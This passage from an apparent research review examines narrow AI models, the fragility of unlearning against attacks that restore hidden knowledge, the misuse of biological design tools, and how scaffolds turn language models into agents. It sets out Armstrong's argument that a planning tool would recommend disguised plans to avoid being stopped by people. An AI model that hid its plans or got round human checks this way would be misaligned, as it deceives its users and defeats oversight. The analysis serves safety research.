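LawZero doesn't appear to have published results from a working Scientist AI. LawZero (2026) announced in late July that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate Scientist AI's main components at scale. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems.

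Some tests wouldn't need the full system. Bengio and colleagues suggest training an existing language model further on labelled data with their objective, then checking whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately. This would break their rule against starting from a language model, but it would need much less compute than training from scratch. They also suggest training many networks, grouping them by loss, and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many in one group would show that R_shell is not small, but finding none would prove little, because a sample of a few thousand networks would almost certainly miss a one-in-a-billion case.

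The method Højmark and colleagues used on o3 might also work on a predictor. Researchers could train one copy on documents saying that its developers reward high estimates of a certain risk, and another on documents saying that they reward low ones. A predictor that does not aim for reward should give the same estimate either way, unless the documents contain real evidence about the risk. If the first copy gave a higher estimate than the second, and the gap grew as training went on, the predictor would be developing the kind of aim its design is supposed to prevent.

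## Narrow models: how they are made and what hazards they keep

LawZero wants its predictor to answer questions about anything, so the predictor's safety depends on training having left it without aims. A narrow model may be safe even if training doesn't achieve this. AlphaFold can only output the shapes of proteins, so it could do very little with an unwanted goal. But narrowness makes a model safer only if developers can keep the model narrow, and only if the one thing it does well isn't dangerous.

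### Four routes to a narrower model

- **Training on one domain's data.** A network that has only ever seen proteins can't write an email.
- **Shrinking a general model.** In pruning, developers delete the parts of a network that matter least to one task, then retrain what remains. In distillation, they train a new and usually smaller network to copy a general model's outputs on that task.
- **Filtering the training data.** Developers remove material on an unwanted subject before pretraining begins.
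- **Unlearning.** Developers train a finished model further until it stops showing knowledge of the unwanted subject.

Filtering and unlearning can reduce misuse, but they leave the model general. Only single-domain training or shrinking could produce a model narrow enough to count as a substitute for a general one.

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) note in *On the creation of narrow AI* that developers typically make specialised models by giving a general model extra training on the task. The resulting model usually keeps most of its general abilities, though it may look narrow because a company sells it to lawyers or programmers.

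### Why a narrow skill may need broad training

Michaud and colleagues tested whether a network can learn a hard skill from examples of that skill alone. Their artificial task used parity, which is whether a group of digits contains an odd or even number of ones. Each input was a row of 64 zeros and ones, and the network had to report the parity of certain positions. Four easy questions each covered a different set of four positions, and one hard question covered all 16.

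Of 40 networks trained on a mix of all five questions, 27 learned the hard one, typically within 200 million examples. None of 40 networks trained on only the hard question had learned it after 2 billion examples. This is likely because a network trained on the mix learns the easy answers first and then only has to combine them. Training on the hard question alone gives a network very little help in finding those intermediate steps.

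If many real skills build on one another like this, a developer who wants a strong narrow model has to train a broader one first, then stop other people from stealing it and colleagues from deploying it. Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived, though, and point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad body of text. Whether a narrow model needs broad training first probably depends on the domain. Protein data can be enough for predicting protein structures, but a model that gives legal advice and was trained only on statutes would lack the everyday knowledge that most legal questions assume.

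### Why skills are hard to cut out

A developer can try to make a narrow model by removing unwanted skills from a general one, but this is harder when skills share artificial neurons, the small units that make up a network. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate families of parity questions, then tried to keep the skill for one family and delete the skill for the other. The two skills often shared neurons. When the researchers pruned as heavily as they could without permanently losing the wanted skill, a little retraining often brought back part of the unwanted skill along with it. The amount varied a lot between networks that differed only in their random starting point.

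Pruning was more successful when the network was first trained on the wanted skill with a penalty for using many neurons. This allowed heavier pruning, and attempts to recover the unwanted skill failed at every level of pruning.

They also pruned Llama 3.2, a language model with a billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), to specialise it in Python code. For a given size and amount of data, pruning and retraining worked better than distilling a new network or training one from scratch. But after retraining, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python, so their method didn't find a distinct set of Python neurons, if the model had one.

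Michaud and colleagues showed how to make a small model that is good at Python, but they didn't test what else their pruned language models could do, so the small model may have kept much of the original's knowledge. They leave open whether a general model is mostly a large collection of separate skills, which someone could in principle extract one at a time, or mostly a single method used for everything. If it is a single method, even careful pruning will not produce a narrow model as strong as the general one.

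### Unlearning mostly hides knowledge

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that explains why unlearning is so easy to undo, reported in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean. When they then trained both models on Korean text, the bilingual one learned the language much faster because the knowledge was still in its parameters.

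Real unlearning methods don't achieve this perfect imitation. The survey *SoK* (2025) concludes that current methods often suppress knowledge instead of erasing it. It describes an attack that recovered 54% of the supposedly forgotten material using only specially chosen prompts. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), attacks that changed the model's parameters often restored performance nearly to its original level.

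Newer methods do somewhat better. The method in *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) makes removed material harder to extract after retraining, though the one in *BLADE* (2026) still weakens under a similar attack. The best counter-evidence comes from *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), where researchers removed facts about five topics from a model and then retaught it two of them. After 1,000 training steps, it answered only 9 of 60 questions about the other three. An attacker who has to supply every fact gains little from retraining the model. This is encouraging for lists of facts, but teaching a model part of a skill, such as writing malicious code, may well bring back the rest.

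Lee, Foote and colleagues found that distilling the unlearned model into a new network with random parameters is a more reliable remedy. The new network copies the old one's behaviour but doesn't inherit the knowledge still hidden in it. In some of their tests, it relearned the unwanted subject almost as slowly as a model that had never seen it. A version that uses less computing damages the old network with random noise instead of starting afresh. It matched the durability of perfect filtering with 60% to 80% of the computing needed to retrain from scratch. The models were small, but the results suggest that a model stays narrow when the unwanted knowledge never entered its network.

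### Keeping the knowledge out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, followed this rule from the start. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had removed material related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a technical list, about 8% of all documents. A less strict version sent some of these documents to a second program, which checked whether each one was about the subject. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

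The researchers measured the effect with exam questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge but are not dangerous to share. They first had to fix the exam, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%. On a stricter version that showed the models one answer at a time, the filtered models scored no better than chance, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on text about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted this training for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). According to O'Brien and colleagues, people can consistently undo safeguards added after pretraining within several hundred steps. Even training on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid the main rival safeguard, but it did not affect the filtered models.

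When the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it about as well as the unfiltered ones. A filtered agent with a search engine can therefore look up much of what its developers left out of its training data. A method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject, made it harder for models to use supplied passages. No combination of defences withstood both retraining and a supplied passage.

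O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 10,000 training steps is not very many, because someone who can run 100 can probably run several thousand more at little extra cost. They expect good training material to be the real obstacle, since the harmless stand-in material and its exam cost more than $200,000 to produce. They suggest that filtering is less reliable against tendencies such as toxic language because a model can pick those up almost anywhere in its training data, whereas precise knowledge comes from a small share of the documents.

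In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used a filter that removes single words and phrases but keeps the rest of the document. They filtered out medical content as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With whole-document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The largest model filtered by word and phrase scored close to chance on two medical exams, slightly worse than normal in biology, and no worse in other subjects.

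Both kinds of filter worked better on larger models. If this trend continued, filtering would be very effective on today's leading models, but they are so much larger that the extrapolation is not yet reliable. Many leading developers already filter some of their data, but when O'Brien and colleagues wrote, none had published precise details of what they removed or how well it worked.

A filter can also remove harmless documents or miss ones it should catch. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) that when O'Brien's classifier catches 98% of the relevant documents, more than half of what it removes is harmless. Missing a few documents can be worse. When the researchers tried to keep Spanish out of a model trained on children's stories, filtering became much less effective once a small share of the Spanish stories slipped through.

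Their alternative is to set aside a small part of the network for the unwanted subject, steer what the model learns about that subject into it, and set that part to zero after training. What the model learns from unlabelled documents on the subject tends to end up there too, so labelling mistakes do less damage. The method slowed general learning by about 6%. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with removable modules, in models of up to 5 billion parameters. A model with a module removed performs much like one trained on filtered data. A developer could therefore offer virology capabilities to a hospital laboratory and withhold them from everyone else. The complete model would still exist, so this approach partly restricts access to a hazardous model and only partly replaces it.

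### How long the narrowness lasts

Two of these research groups measured how much text on the missing subject a model must train on to predict such text as well as an ordinary model does. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also tested a new method that goes beyond filtering, in which every 50 ordinary training steps were followed by one that made the model worse at medicine. The table gives the amount of text in millions of tokens.

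| How the developers removed the subject | Shilov and colleagues: biology, 254 million parameters | Glarou and Jaggi: medicine, 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 | 0.15 |
| Filtering whole documents | 85 to 92 | 0.10 |
| Filtering words and phrases | not tested | 0.23 |
| Confining it to removable parameters | 92 | not tested |
| Suppressing it throughout pretraining | not tested | 2.09 |

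Glarou and Jaggi's method lasted about 20 times as long as filtering alone, and its advantage grew with model size. But results differ far more between the two studies than between the methods within each. Filtering held for at least 85 million tokens in one study, while 100,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel, undid it in the other. The studies also differ on whether filtering whole documents outlasts unlearning.

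The choice of test probably explains part of the difference. Glarou and Jaggi retrained their models on medical journal articles and measured how well the models predicted more of the same. A model can quickly improve at this by learning how such articles are written, without learning much medicine. O'Brien and colleagues used exam questions, and their models resisted relearning through 300 million tokens of retraining. A claim that a model will still lack knowledge after a given amount of retraining therefore means little unless it specifies the test.

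Models trained on only one domain stay narrow most reliably. AlphaFold, for example, has no hidden general ability to recover, and anyone who wanted a general agent would have to train a general model without any help from AlphaFold. This comes close to the chemical industry's requirement that a reduction in hazard be "permanent and inseparable". Distilling one task into a new network should be nearly as durable, provided the network copies nothing outside that task. Nobody has shown that pruned language models stay narrow. If dangerous material was filtered out of a model's training data, ordinary users probably can't restore the missing knowledge because they don't have the material, but a determined group with the right text probably can. Unlearning without distillation is the least durable of these methods, and developers shouldn't rely on it once they have released a model's parameters.

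### What narrowness does about misalignment

Michaud and colleagues suggest that narrow systems could reduce the risk of losing control of AI, because a system needs a wide range of skills to operate independently in the world. They also expect the internal workings of narrow models to be easier to understand, and their properties easier to prove. They give these as reasons to study narrow models but didn't test these claims.

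The argument about skills is still fairly strong, because it doesn't depend on the model's aims. If a protein model learned an unwanted aim, the worst it could do by itself is return wrong structures, and chemists would begin to notice when their experiments failed. The argument still doesn't apply to a narrow model for breaking into computers.

### Misuse inside the domain

Making a model narrow does much less to prevent misuse, because the harmful use may rely on exactly what the model is good at. The best-known demonstration is from 2022, by Fabio Urbina and colleagues. Their company used a narrow model to search for new medicines, and they normally had it avoid toxic molecules. As an exercise for a conference on threats from new technology, they had it look for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours it generated about 40,000 candidates, including several known chemical weapons.

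The researchers made none of these molecules, and making a weapon takes much more than a list of candidates. But the model produced that list under human control and without needing general abilities. It was dangerous because it could predict which molecules are poisonous, the same ability the company used to keep patients safe. A developer can't remove that ability without making the model worse at finding medicines.

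Biological design models raise the same problem. Smith, Rose and colleagues describe these tools as "narrow but highly capable" in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, a policy paper from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and warn that the tools could help with several steps in making a biological weapon. The centre later worked with RAND, an American research organisation, on an index of 57 leading tools. All 57 are narrow, yet according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, the two organisations rated 13 of them "Red", meaning high concern.

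These models also have far fewer safeguards than the general ones they might replace. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a 2026 study by the research group Epoch AI, found documented safeguards for only 3.2% of the models in a database of biological AI, which included general language models that can do biology. The figure was 95% for the most advanced language models and 1.4% for biological models that aren't language models. Some developers may have safeguards they didn't document, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

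A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can monitor how people use it and train it to refuse harmful requests. But biological models are mostly small, and their developers typically publish the parameters, so anyone can run a copy and remove any safeguards that came with it. The main safeguard that can still work is leaving hazardous data out of training.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested data filtering as a safeguard on protein models with up to 3 billion parameters. Leaving out data on viruses made the models worse at predictions about viruses and hardly affected their other work, and the effect grew with model size. But a modest amount of further training on the missing data restored nearly all the lost performance. The researchers conclude that filtering isn't a robust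 safeguard by itself, and that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data.

The weaknesses of current biological models provide some protection, though this will probably shrink as the models improve. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), a review that Nikki Teran wrote for the non-profit, which works on nuclear and biological threats, notes that these models still perform poorly on cases unlike their training data, including the effects of mutations in viruses. Using their output also takes laboratory skill and equipment, although a general agent that can operate the models may supply some of the expertise a user lacks.

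Most policy proposals therefore concentrate on people, data and materials. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND report with nine measures, including protecting biological tools and datasets and making the materials for a weapon harder to obtain. NTI recommends managed access, in which developers would sort tools by risk, give different users different levels of access, and check that users have a legitimate purpose. Teran reports that American legislators from both parties have introduced a bill that would require DNA synthesis companies to check what they are making and for whom.

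These are sensible measures, but nearly all are barriers and procedures, which rank below substitution in the hierarchy of controls. Replacing a general agent with a narrow biological model removes most of the worry about what the system might do by itself. At present, people mostly do not apply the ordinary controls that the remaining hazard requires.

Few narrow models raise this problem. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes tools that help design or engineer organisms from the many that only classify, interpret or check quality. A weather model or a route planner would be even less useful to a criminal.

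### Error and misplaced trust

Narrow systems also do harm when nobody misuses them and they have no aims. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a tool from Epic, an American maker of hospital records software. The tool was designed only to predict which patients would develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed highly accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

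The tool's inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This predicts sepsis very well in old records, because doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect sepsis. But on a real ward the prediction is useful only before a doctor suspects sepsis, so the tests had in effect given the tool part of the answer.

Suppose 30 patients in a hospital develop sepsis in a month. A warning tool that misses two thirds of them flags only 10. The other 20 are no worse off if staff watch patients as closely as before, but if staff have come to assume that no alarm means no sepsis, they may notice the illness later than they would have without the tool. False alarms cause the opposite problem, because a doctor who has dismissed 50 of them may also dismiss a real one. Removing autonomy would not prevent these harms, because the tool only advises and a person makes every decision.

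Narrow systems can also cause problems together that none would cause alone. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in US share prices to which automated trading probably contributed. Regulators responded by introducing new automatic trading halts as safeguards.

Aguirre adds in Keep The Future Human that narrow systems may fail in unusual situations because they are narrow. A person who sees an antibiotic on a patient's chart can tell that the doctor suspects an infection, but a model trained only on columns of hospital data lacks that background knowledge and can't warn anyone that something is wrong with the question.

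### Are narrow models easier to test?

Supporters of narrow models can reply that all these hazards are limited. A sepsis tool can fail to predict sepsis, but it can do little else, so its testers know roughly where to look for failures. The evidence that the hazards are limited is stronger than the evidence that testers know where to look.

Maiwald and colleagues found that models trained without some families of viruses remained worse at predictions about those families but mostly kept their ability with others. The models didn't pick up the missing ability from related subjects, so the data a developer leaves out is a reasonable guide to what the model will lack. The assessors for RAND's index could likewise rate each tool by what it does, and most of the 57 tools fell outside the Red category. Nobody could clear a general agent this way, because its functions include whatever its users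 think to ask for.

Even a narrow model can be hard to test. The sepsis tool answered a single yes-or-no question, and its developer still made a mistake in testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor say such mistakes were hard to catch because the model was complex and could draw on a large number of facts. They also looked at about 50 kinds of systems that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them. Most use simple statistical methods that are decades old, and Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason. A narrow model that is a large neural network can be as hard to understand as a general one.

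A flawed test is easier to discover when the model is narrow, though narrowness doesn't ensure that the first test is right. Once the sepsis tool was in use, hospitals could measure its failure by comparing its predictions with which patients developed sepsis. Tests of general systems can miss whole categories of behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which behaved bizarrely in long conversations, apparently because its developers hadn't expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns.

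Rules and standards also suit narrow systems better. Ziosi and colleagues point out that existing standards for managing AI risks were mostly written with narrow systems in mind. They also note that methods for foreseeing misuse are least developed for general models, whose abilities change with the prompt and the surrounding software. Misuse is still difficult to foresee for a narrow model in a hazardous domain. Maiwald and colleagues could measure how well their models made predictions about viruses, but no benchmark yet translates such scores into a risk of harm.

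An advantage in testing also helps little if nobody runs the tests. Epoch AI found documented risk assessments for only 2.5% of the biological models in its database, and most of those assessments were for advanced language models.

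## How tools are turned into agents

Tests of a tool cover the version its developer released. Users can connect that version to other software within hours, and the combined system may do things nobody tested. Under Guide 51, this would probably count as reasonably foreseeable misuse, since almost anyone with a capable language model has some tedious task they would like it to finish alone. Whether a substitute stays non-agentic therefore depends on how hard it is for different people to turn it into an agent.

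### The agent loop

A question-answering model becomes an agent when ordinary software does the following:

1. It takes a goal from a person, such as repairing a program that fails its tests.
2. It sends the model the goal and a list of permitted actions, and asks for the next action.
3. It reads the model's reply, which might be a command to list the files in a folder.
4. It runs the command.
5. It adds the command and its result to the earlier text, and sends everything back to the model.
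6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until the model asks to stop or reaches a limit.

When a tool is turned into an agent, the model still only answers queries. It repeatedly gets the same query, which is what to do next given everything that has happened so far.

This software is the scaffold, which many programmers call a harness. According to *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), it also manages what the model reads, offers it tools and enforces permissions. Permissions matter a good deal for substitution. The system is still a tool if the software waits for a person to approve the command before step 4, but it becomes an agent if someone turns off that wait, which may take one line of code.

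The loop also works with a model that never proposes actions. Software can list several possible actions, use a predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve the goal, and run the one with the highest estimate. (Bengio and colleagues exclude agents built around their predictor from their safety case.) Some existing scaffolds work similarly. In Triframe, which METR (2026) describes, some copies of a model propose actions, other copies only rate them, and the software runs the action with the highest rating.

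Someone has to add the loop that turns a tool into an agent. A user can write it, or a vendor can build it into a product. An older idea is that a planning tool could recommend its own conversion into an agent.

### Armstrong's argument

Stuart Armstrong, who also co-designed the counterfactual oracle, set out this possibility in *Tools want to become agents*. The title is loose, because the argument doesn't require the tool to want anything. It goes roughly like this:

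1. Someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal, using only the resources that person controls.
2. The best plan is the one that uses those resources most effectively.
3. The tool is itself one of those resources, and if it is very intelligent, it is an exceptionally effective one.
4. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal.

A tool's plan could produce an agent without stating it openly. A long and complicated plan could create an agent as a side effect, or a plan could copy the tool's software into an agent. A plan could also lead people to consult the tool constantly and always do what it recommends.

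One objection in the discussion below the essay is that most requests are finite. If someone tells a tool to make a million paperclips and stop, creating an agent that never stops would disobey the instruction. The reply is that a tool can stop calculating as instructed and still give its user a plan that builds an agent, because stopping the calculation does not limit the plan's effects.

Another objector pointed out that people ask Google Maps for directions every day and it never recommends being turned into an agent. The defenders answered that Google's engineers had already limited its search to routes. Both sides seem right. A planner that can output only routes can't recommend its own conversion, so the argument doesn't apply to it, but it is also no longer a general planner.

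A third exchange was about whether a tool would deceive its users, which the objector saw no reason to expect. If a tool asked for the most efficient way to cure cancer replied that its users should remove its restrictions and let it do the work, they could easily refuse. But suppose the tool ranks plans by their overall chance of success. An honestly described plan would work 90% of the time if nobody interfered, but people would stop it 80% of the time, so its overall chance is 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%. A disguised version would work only 80% of the time if nobody interfered, but people would stop it just 10% of the time, so its overall chance is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. The tool would therefore recommend the disguised version, even with no motive to deceive.

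The argument works only if the tool's score includes how people will react to the description of a plan. Yudkowsky's worry about explanations depends on the same condition. The fourth step is also doubtful for ordinary problems, since an agent adds little when someone asks for a recipe. Armstrong called the argument "somewhat weaker" than a related one about other kinds of AI. He said it certainly held in a toy example, and that the real question was how far the example generalised.

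Language models don't search through all possible plans and rank them by predicted success, so the argument doesn't describe them directly, though its mildest version may still apply. A manager who carries out whatever a chatbot recommends and reports back with the results is doing steps 4 and 5 of the loop by hand. This system is slower than an agent, but the manager is no longer much of a safeguard.

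One participant in the discussion worried that people would gradually turn a tool into an agent through small changes that each looked sensible at the time, and this is roughly what happened next.

### From GPT-3 to coding agents

In June 2020, OpenAI began offering outside developers its language models, including GPT-3, through a "text in, text out" interface (OpenAI, 2020). VentureBeat reported that only qualified customers would get access, but about a month after the launch, *GPT-3 demos*, an issue of the newsletter Dynamically Typed, described a system that turned plain English into terminal commands. A person still had to run the commands, but the hard part of step 3 already worked.

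In 2021 OpenAI invited businesses to build on Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 trained on computer code. The company said Codex could interpret simple commands and "execute them on the user's behalf".

By December 2022 a hobbyist could do the same. *Ask a computer! A toy powered by GPT-3 and reckless abandon* (2022) describes a small program that runs the agent loop once. It asks GPT-3 for a command likely to answer a question about the user's computer, runs the command, and gives the output to the model so that it can answer. Its author called the program "ill-advised" and identified running unchecked commands as the reckless part.

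In April 2023, *Fortune* described AutoGPT and BabyAGI, free programs that gave GPT-4 a goal, such as gaining Twitter followers, and ran it repeatedly so it could write and carry out its own list of tasks. Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain* reports that AutoGPT received more than 100,000 stars, a kind of public bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub in less than a month.

The programs attracted a lot of attention but were poor at finishing work. A reviewer for Tom's Hardware tried both and could not find "a single practical use case where they do a good job". METR (2024) later tested an August 2023 version of AutoGPT, the most popular program for turning a chatbot into an agent, and found that it did noticeably worse than METR's own very simple loop around the same model.

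Some researchers already expected that to change. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques that developers can apply after a model's initial training, including scaffolds, better prompts and tools such as web browsers. It compared them by estimating how much extra training computation would have produced the same improvement. Some techniques improved models as much as using 10 to 100 times the training computation would have.

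Agents first became useful to large numbers of professionals in programming. In 2025 a growing number of open-source developers adopted agentic tools such as Claude Code and Codex (OpenAI had by then reused the name for a coding agent). The vendors of these tools supplied the loop, so users no longer had to write one. This adoption complicated METR's (2026) attempt to measure how much AI speeds programmers up. The experiment assigned each task at random to be done with or without AI, and METR found it increasingly difficult to recruit developers and keep them in the study.

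### Is it the scaffold or the training?

An agent loop is trivial to write, but the AutoGPT experience suggests that getting useful work out of one is difficult. Agents improved enormously after 2023, and the safety value of never training a model to act depends on whether better training or better scaffolds caused most of that improvement. A model never trained to act offers some real protection if the cause was mostly training, but little if it was mostly scaffolds, because anyone can write a good scaffold later.

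Separating the effect of training from that of the surrounding tools and prompts requires experiments that change one and hold the other fixed. METR's 2024 study varied each in turn, on 195 tasks that included programming, simple hacking exercises and research questions. In METR's basic loop, the raw version of GPT-4, which had only been pretrained, succeeded on 5% of the tasks. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further, succeeded on 30% in the same loop. METR then spent considerable effort on better tools and prompts, and added a second model that picked the best of eight proposed actions at every step. This raised the rate to 38%, an increase that could be due to chance.

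METR had spent only a day or two adapting its prompts to the raw model, so more work might have narrowed the first gap. The later improvements came from more than scaffolding, since METR had trained the second model on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

Later studies mostly use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults and feature requests from public Python projects. An agent solves one if its changes make the failing tests pass without breaking others. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model that was good at writing code but had little ability to work as an agent. Running in OpenHands, a standard scaffold, it solved 6.2% of the problems. Training it on records of stronger models doing this kind of work raised its score to 57.8%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 61.4%. The trained model ran in a simplified version of OpenHands,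 so nearly all of the gain must have come from training.

Scaffold improvements look modest next to this. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared elaborate scaffolds with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that does little more than run the model's commands. The table lists the main comparisons.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
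| OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 (METR) | Basic loop | 5% | 30% |
| Better tools, prompts and choice of actions (METR) | GPT-4, June 2023 | 30% | 38% |
| Training Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to act (Song and colleagues) | Nearly the same scaffold | 6.2% | 61.4% |
| Minimal scaffold replaced by OpenHands (Hu and colleagues) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 66.4% |
| Minimal scaffold replaced by OpenHands (Hu and colleagues) | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 70.4% |

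In the last two rows, the benefit of an elaborate scaffold shrinks as the model improves. Hu and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own tests on a harder set of repairs. The strongest DeepSeek model solved 34.3% with a full commercial-style scaffold and 33.7% with the minimal one.

A scaffold can't make up for a model's inability to act as an agent. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) lists scores in mini-SWE-agent of 9.0% for the untrained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 74.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Qwen model therefore performed poorly in two quite different scaffolds.

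Some of what an agent learns in training is mundane, such as recognizing when it has finished a task. Early in reinforcement learning, Song and colleagues' model hit a limit on time or text length in about a fifth of its attempts. In roughly a quarter of those, it had already fixed the fault but kept writing tests instead of submitting its answer.

### The case for scaffolds

Scaffolds matter more when models write whole programs from scratch, which Hu and colleagues also tested. Elaborate scaffolds helped the strongest models most. Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 with the minimal scaffold and 52.3 with Claude Code. In one task, the agent had to recreate a program by studying how the original behaved. It ran 133 experiments on the original and passed 25% of the tests with the minimal scaffold, but ran only 43 and passed 68% with a better-organised one.

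Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results for 18 models on a public leaderboard that runs the same model in different scaffolds. After accounting for the benchmark and the cost of each run, they found that the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model. In the most extreme cases, switching scaffolds gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price.

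This contradicts the training results less than it seems to. The leaderboard compares only leading models, with no equivalent of the raw GPT-4 or the untrained Qwen model, so differences between its models are bound to look smaller. Gundlach and colleagues also stress that their results depend on the one general-purpose scaffold they used as a baseline. Their data show that a good scaffold can make an agent much cheaper to run, which affects how many agents people use, but not that a scaffold can make an agent out of a model that hasn't been trained to take actions.

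The two also interact. Song and colleagues collected figures showing that gpt-oss-120b scores 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified in OpenAI's own scaffold, but *SWE-TRACE* reports only 26.0% in mini-SWE-agent. Other settings may have differed, but the 36-point gap suggests that a model can depend heavily on the kind of scaffold its developer had in mind. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that companies such as Anthropic gain by training a model inside the scaffold they sell with it.

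If so, outsiders with a homemade loop should do much worse than the vendor, at least with the vendor's best models. METR checked this in February 2026 using "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well in a simple loop that acts, looks at the result and repeats as it did in Claude Code. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code came out ahead 50.7% of the time, about what you would expect if the two were equally good. GPT-5 did slightly worse in Codex than in Triframe, though this difference could also be due to chance.

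*You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique of METR's measurements, argues the opposite. It holds that much of the recent improvement in real work came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR's own scaffold is "almost certainly worse". METR's comparison counts against the second claim, but not necessarily the first. Claude Code and Codex are products for people who check and correct the work, whereas METR's tasks run without human supervision, so a scaffold could greatly help a programmer without improving what an agent can do alone.

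Unattended agents are the more worrying kind for substitution, and a simple loop seems to be enough to turn a model into one. If a vendor trains a model to act but sells it only as a chatbot, a competent programmer can restore nearly all of its ability to act.

### How long an untrained model stays a tool

A developer could instead sell a model that was never trained to act as an agent. The evidence above suggests that running such a model in a loop produces a bad agent. But anyone who also has the model's parameters can do that training themselves, and its price has fallen sharply.

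Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, trained an open model with 32 billion parameters to solve 54.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Generating the training data and running the training cost about $2,000 in total. Their method works like this:

1. A stronger "teacher" agent receives a random function from some existing program and a vague instruction to fix a certain kind of problem in it.
2. The teacher makes a change and writes a description of it.
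3. The teacher starts again with only the description and tries to reproduce the change.
4. The researchers compare the two versions line by line, and keep records of the work in which they overlap enough.
5. They train the smaller model to imitate those records.

Nobody checks whether the change was correct, and Shen and colleagues found that checking made almost no difference at the scale they tested. *Open Coding Agents* (2026), the announcement from Ai2, the non-profit laboratory behind the work, says that records of how a developer approaches a problem matter more than correct code. This suggests that the training mostly teaches a way of working, and that the knowledge of programming is already in the model. Ai2 says that matching the best earlier fully open result costs about $400 and a single researcher did most of the work.

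Other papers report similar results. *TRACE* (2026) raised an open model's score on SWE-bench Verified by 15 points, to 41%, with a few small add-on modules, each changing only 5.3% of the model's parameters. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) concludes that a modest number of well-chosen examples is enough if the model already understands code and can use tools.

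These studies have limits. The cheap methods need a stronger agent to learn from, though Shen and colleagues used models that anyone can download. They also train mostly for one kind of work. A model that can repair Python projects half the time is far less capable than the agents that carried out dozens of hours of intrusion in 2026. Still, a company, a criminal group or a determined student can afford a few thousand dollars. Once a developer releases the parameters of a capable general model, it seems safest to assume that someone will turn it into an agent of similar ability.

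The protection lasts longer if users can reach the model only through the developer's servers and can't train it, but how much longer is uncertain. The 5% that raw GPT-4 scored is the best direct measurement, and GPT-4 is now an old model. A much more capable model might be able to follow written instructions for acting as an agent without any special training, and none of these studies tested one.

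### Narrow models inside agents

Running AlphaFold in a loop won't turn it into a general agent, because it can't read a goal or choose a command, but a general agent can use it as a tool. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews "AI scientists", systems that propose hypotheses and experiments, test ideas with computational tools and in laboratories, and analyse the results. Laboratory work has confirmed findings from several of these systems.

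An agent searching for an antibody against a new strain of a virus might use a language model to suggest changes to a known antibody. The scaffold passes the new sequence to one narrow model that predicts its shape and another that estimates how tightly it will bind. The language model uses these results to choose the best candidates and suggest further changes. The narrow models do the same work they would do for a human biologist, and only the language model and its scaffold make the system an agent.

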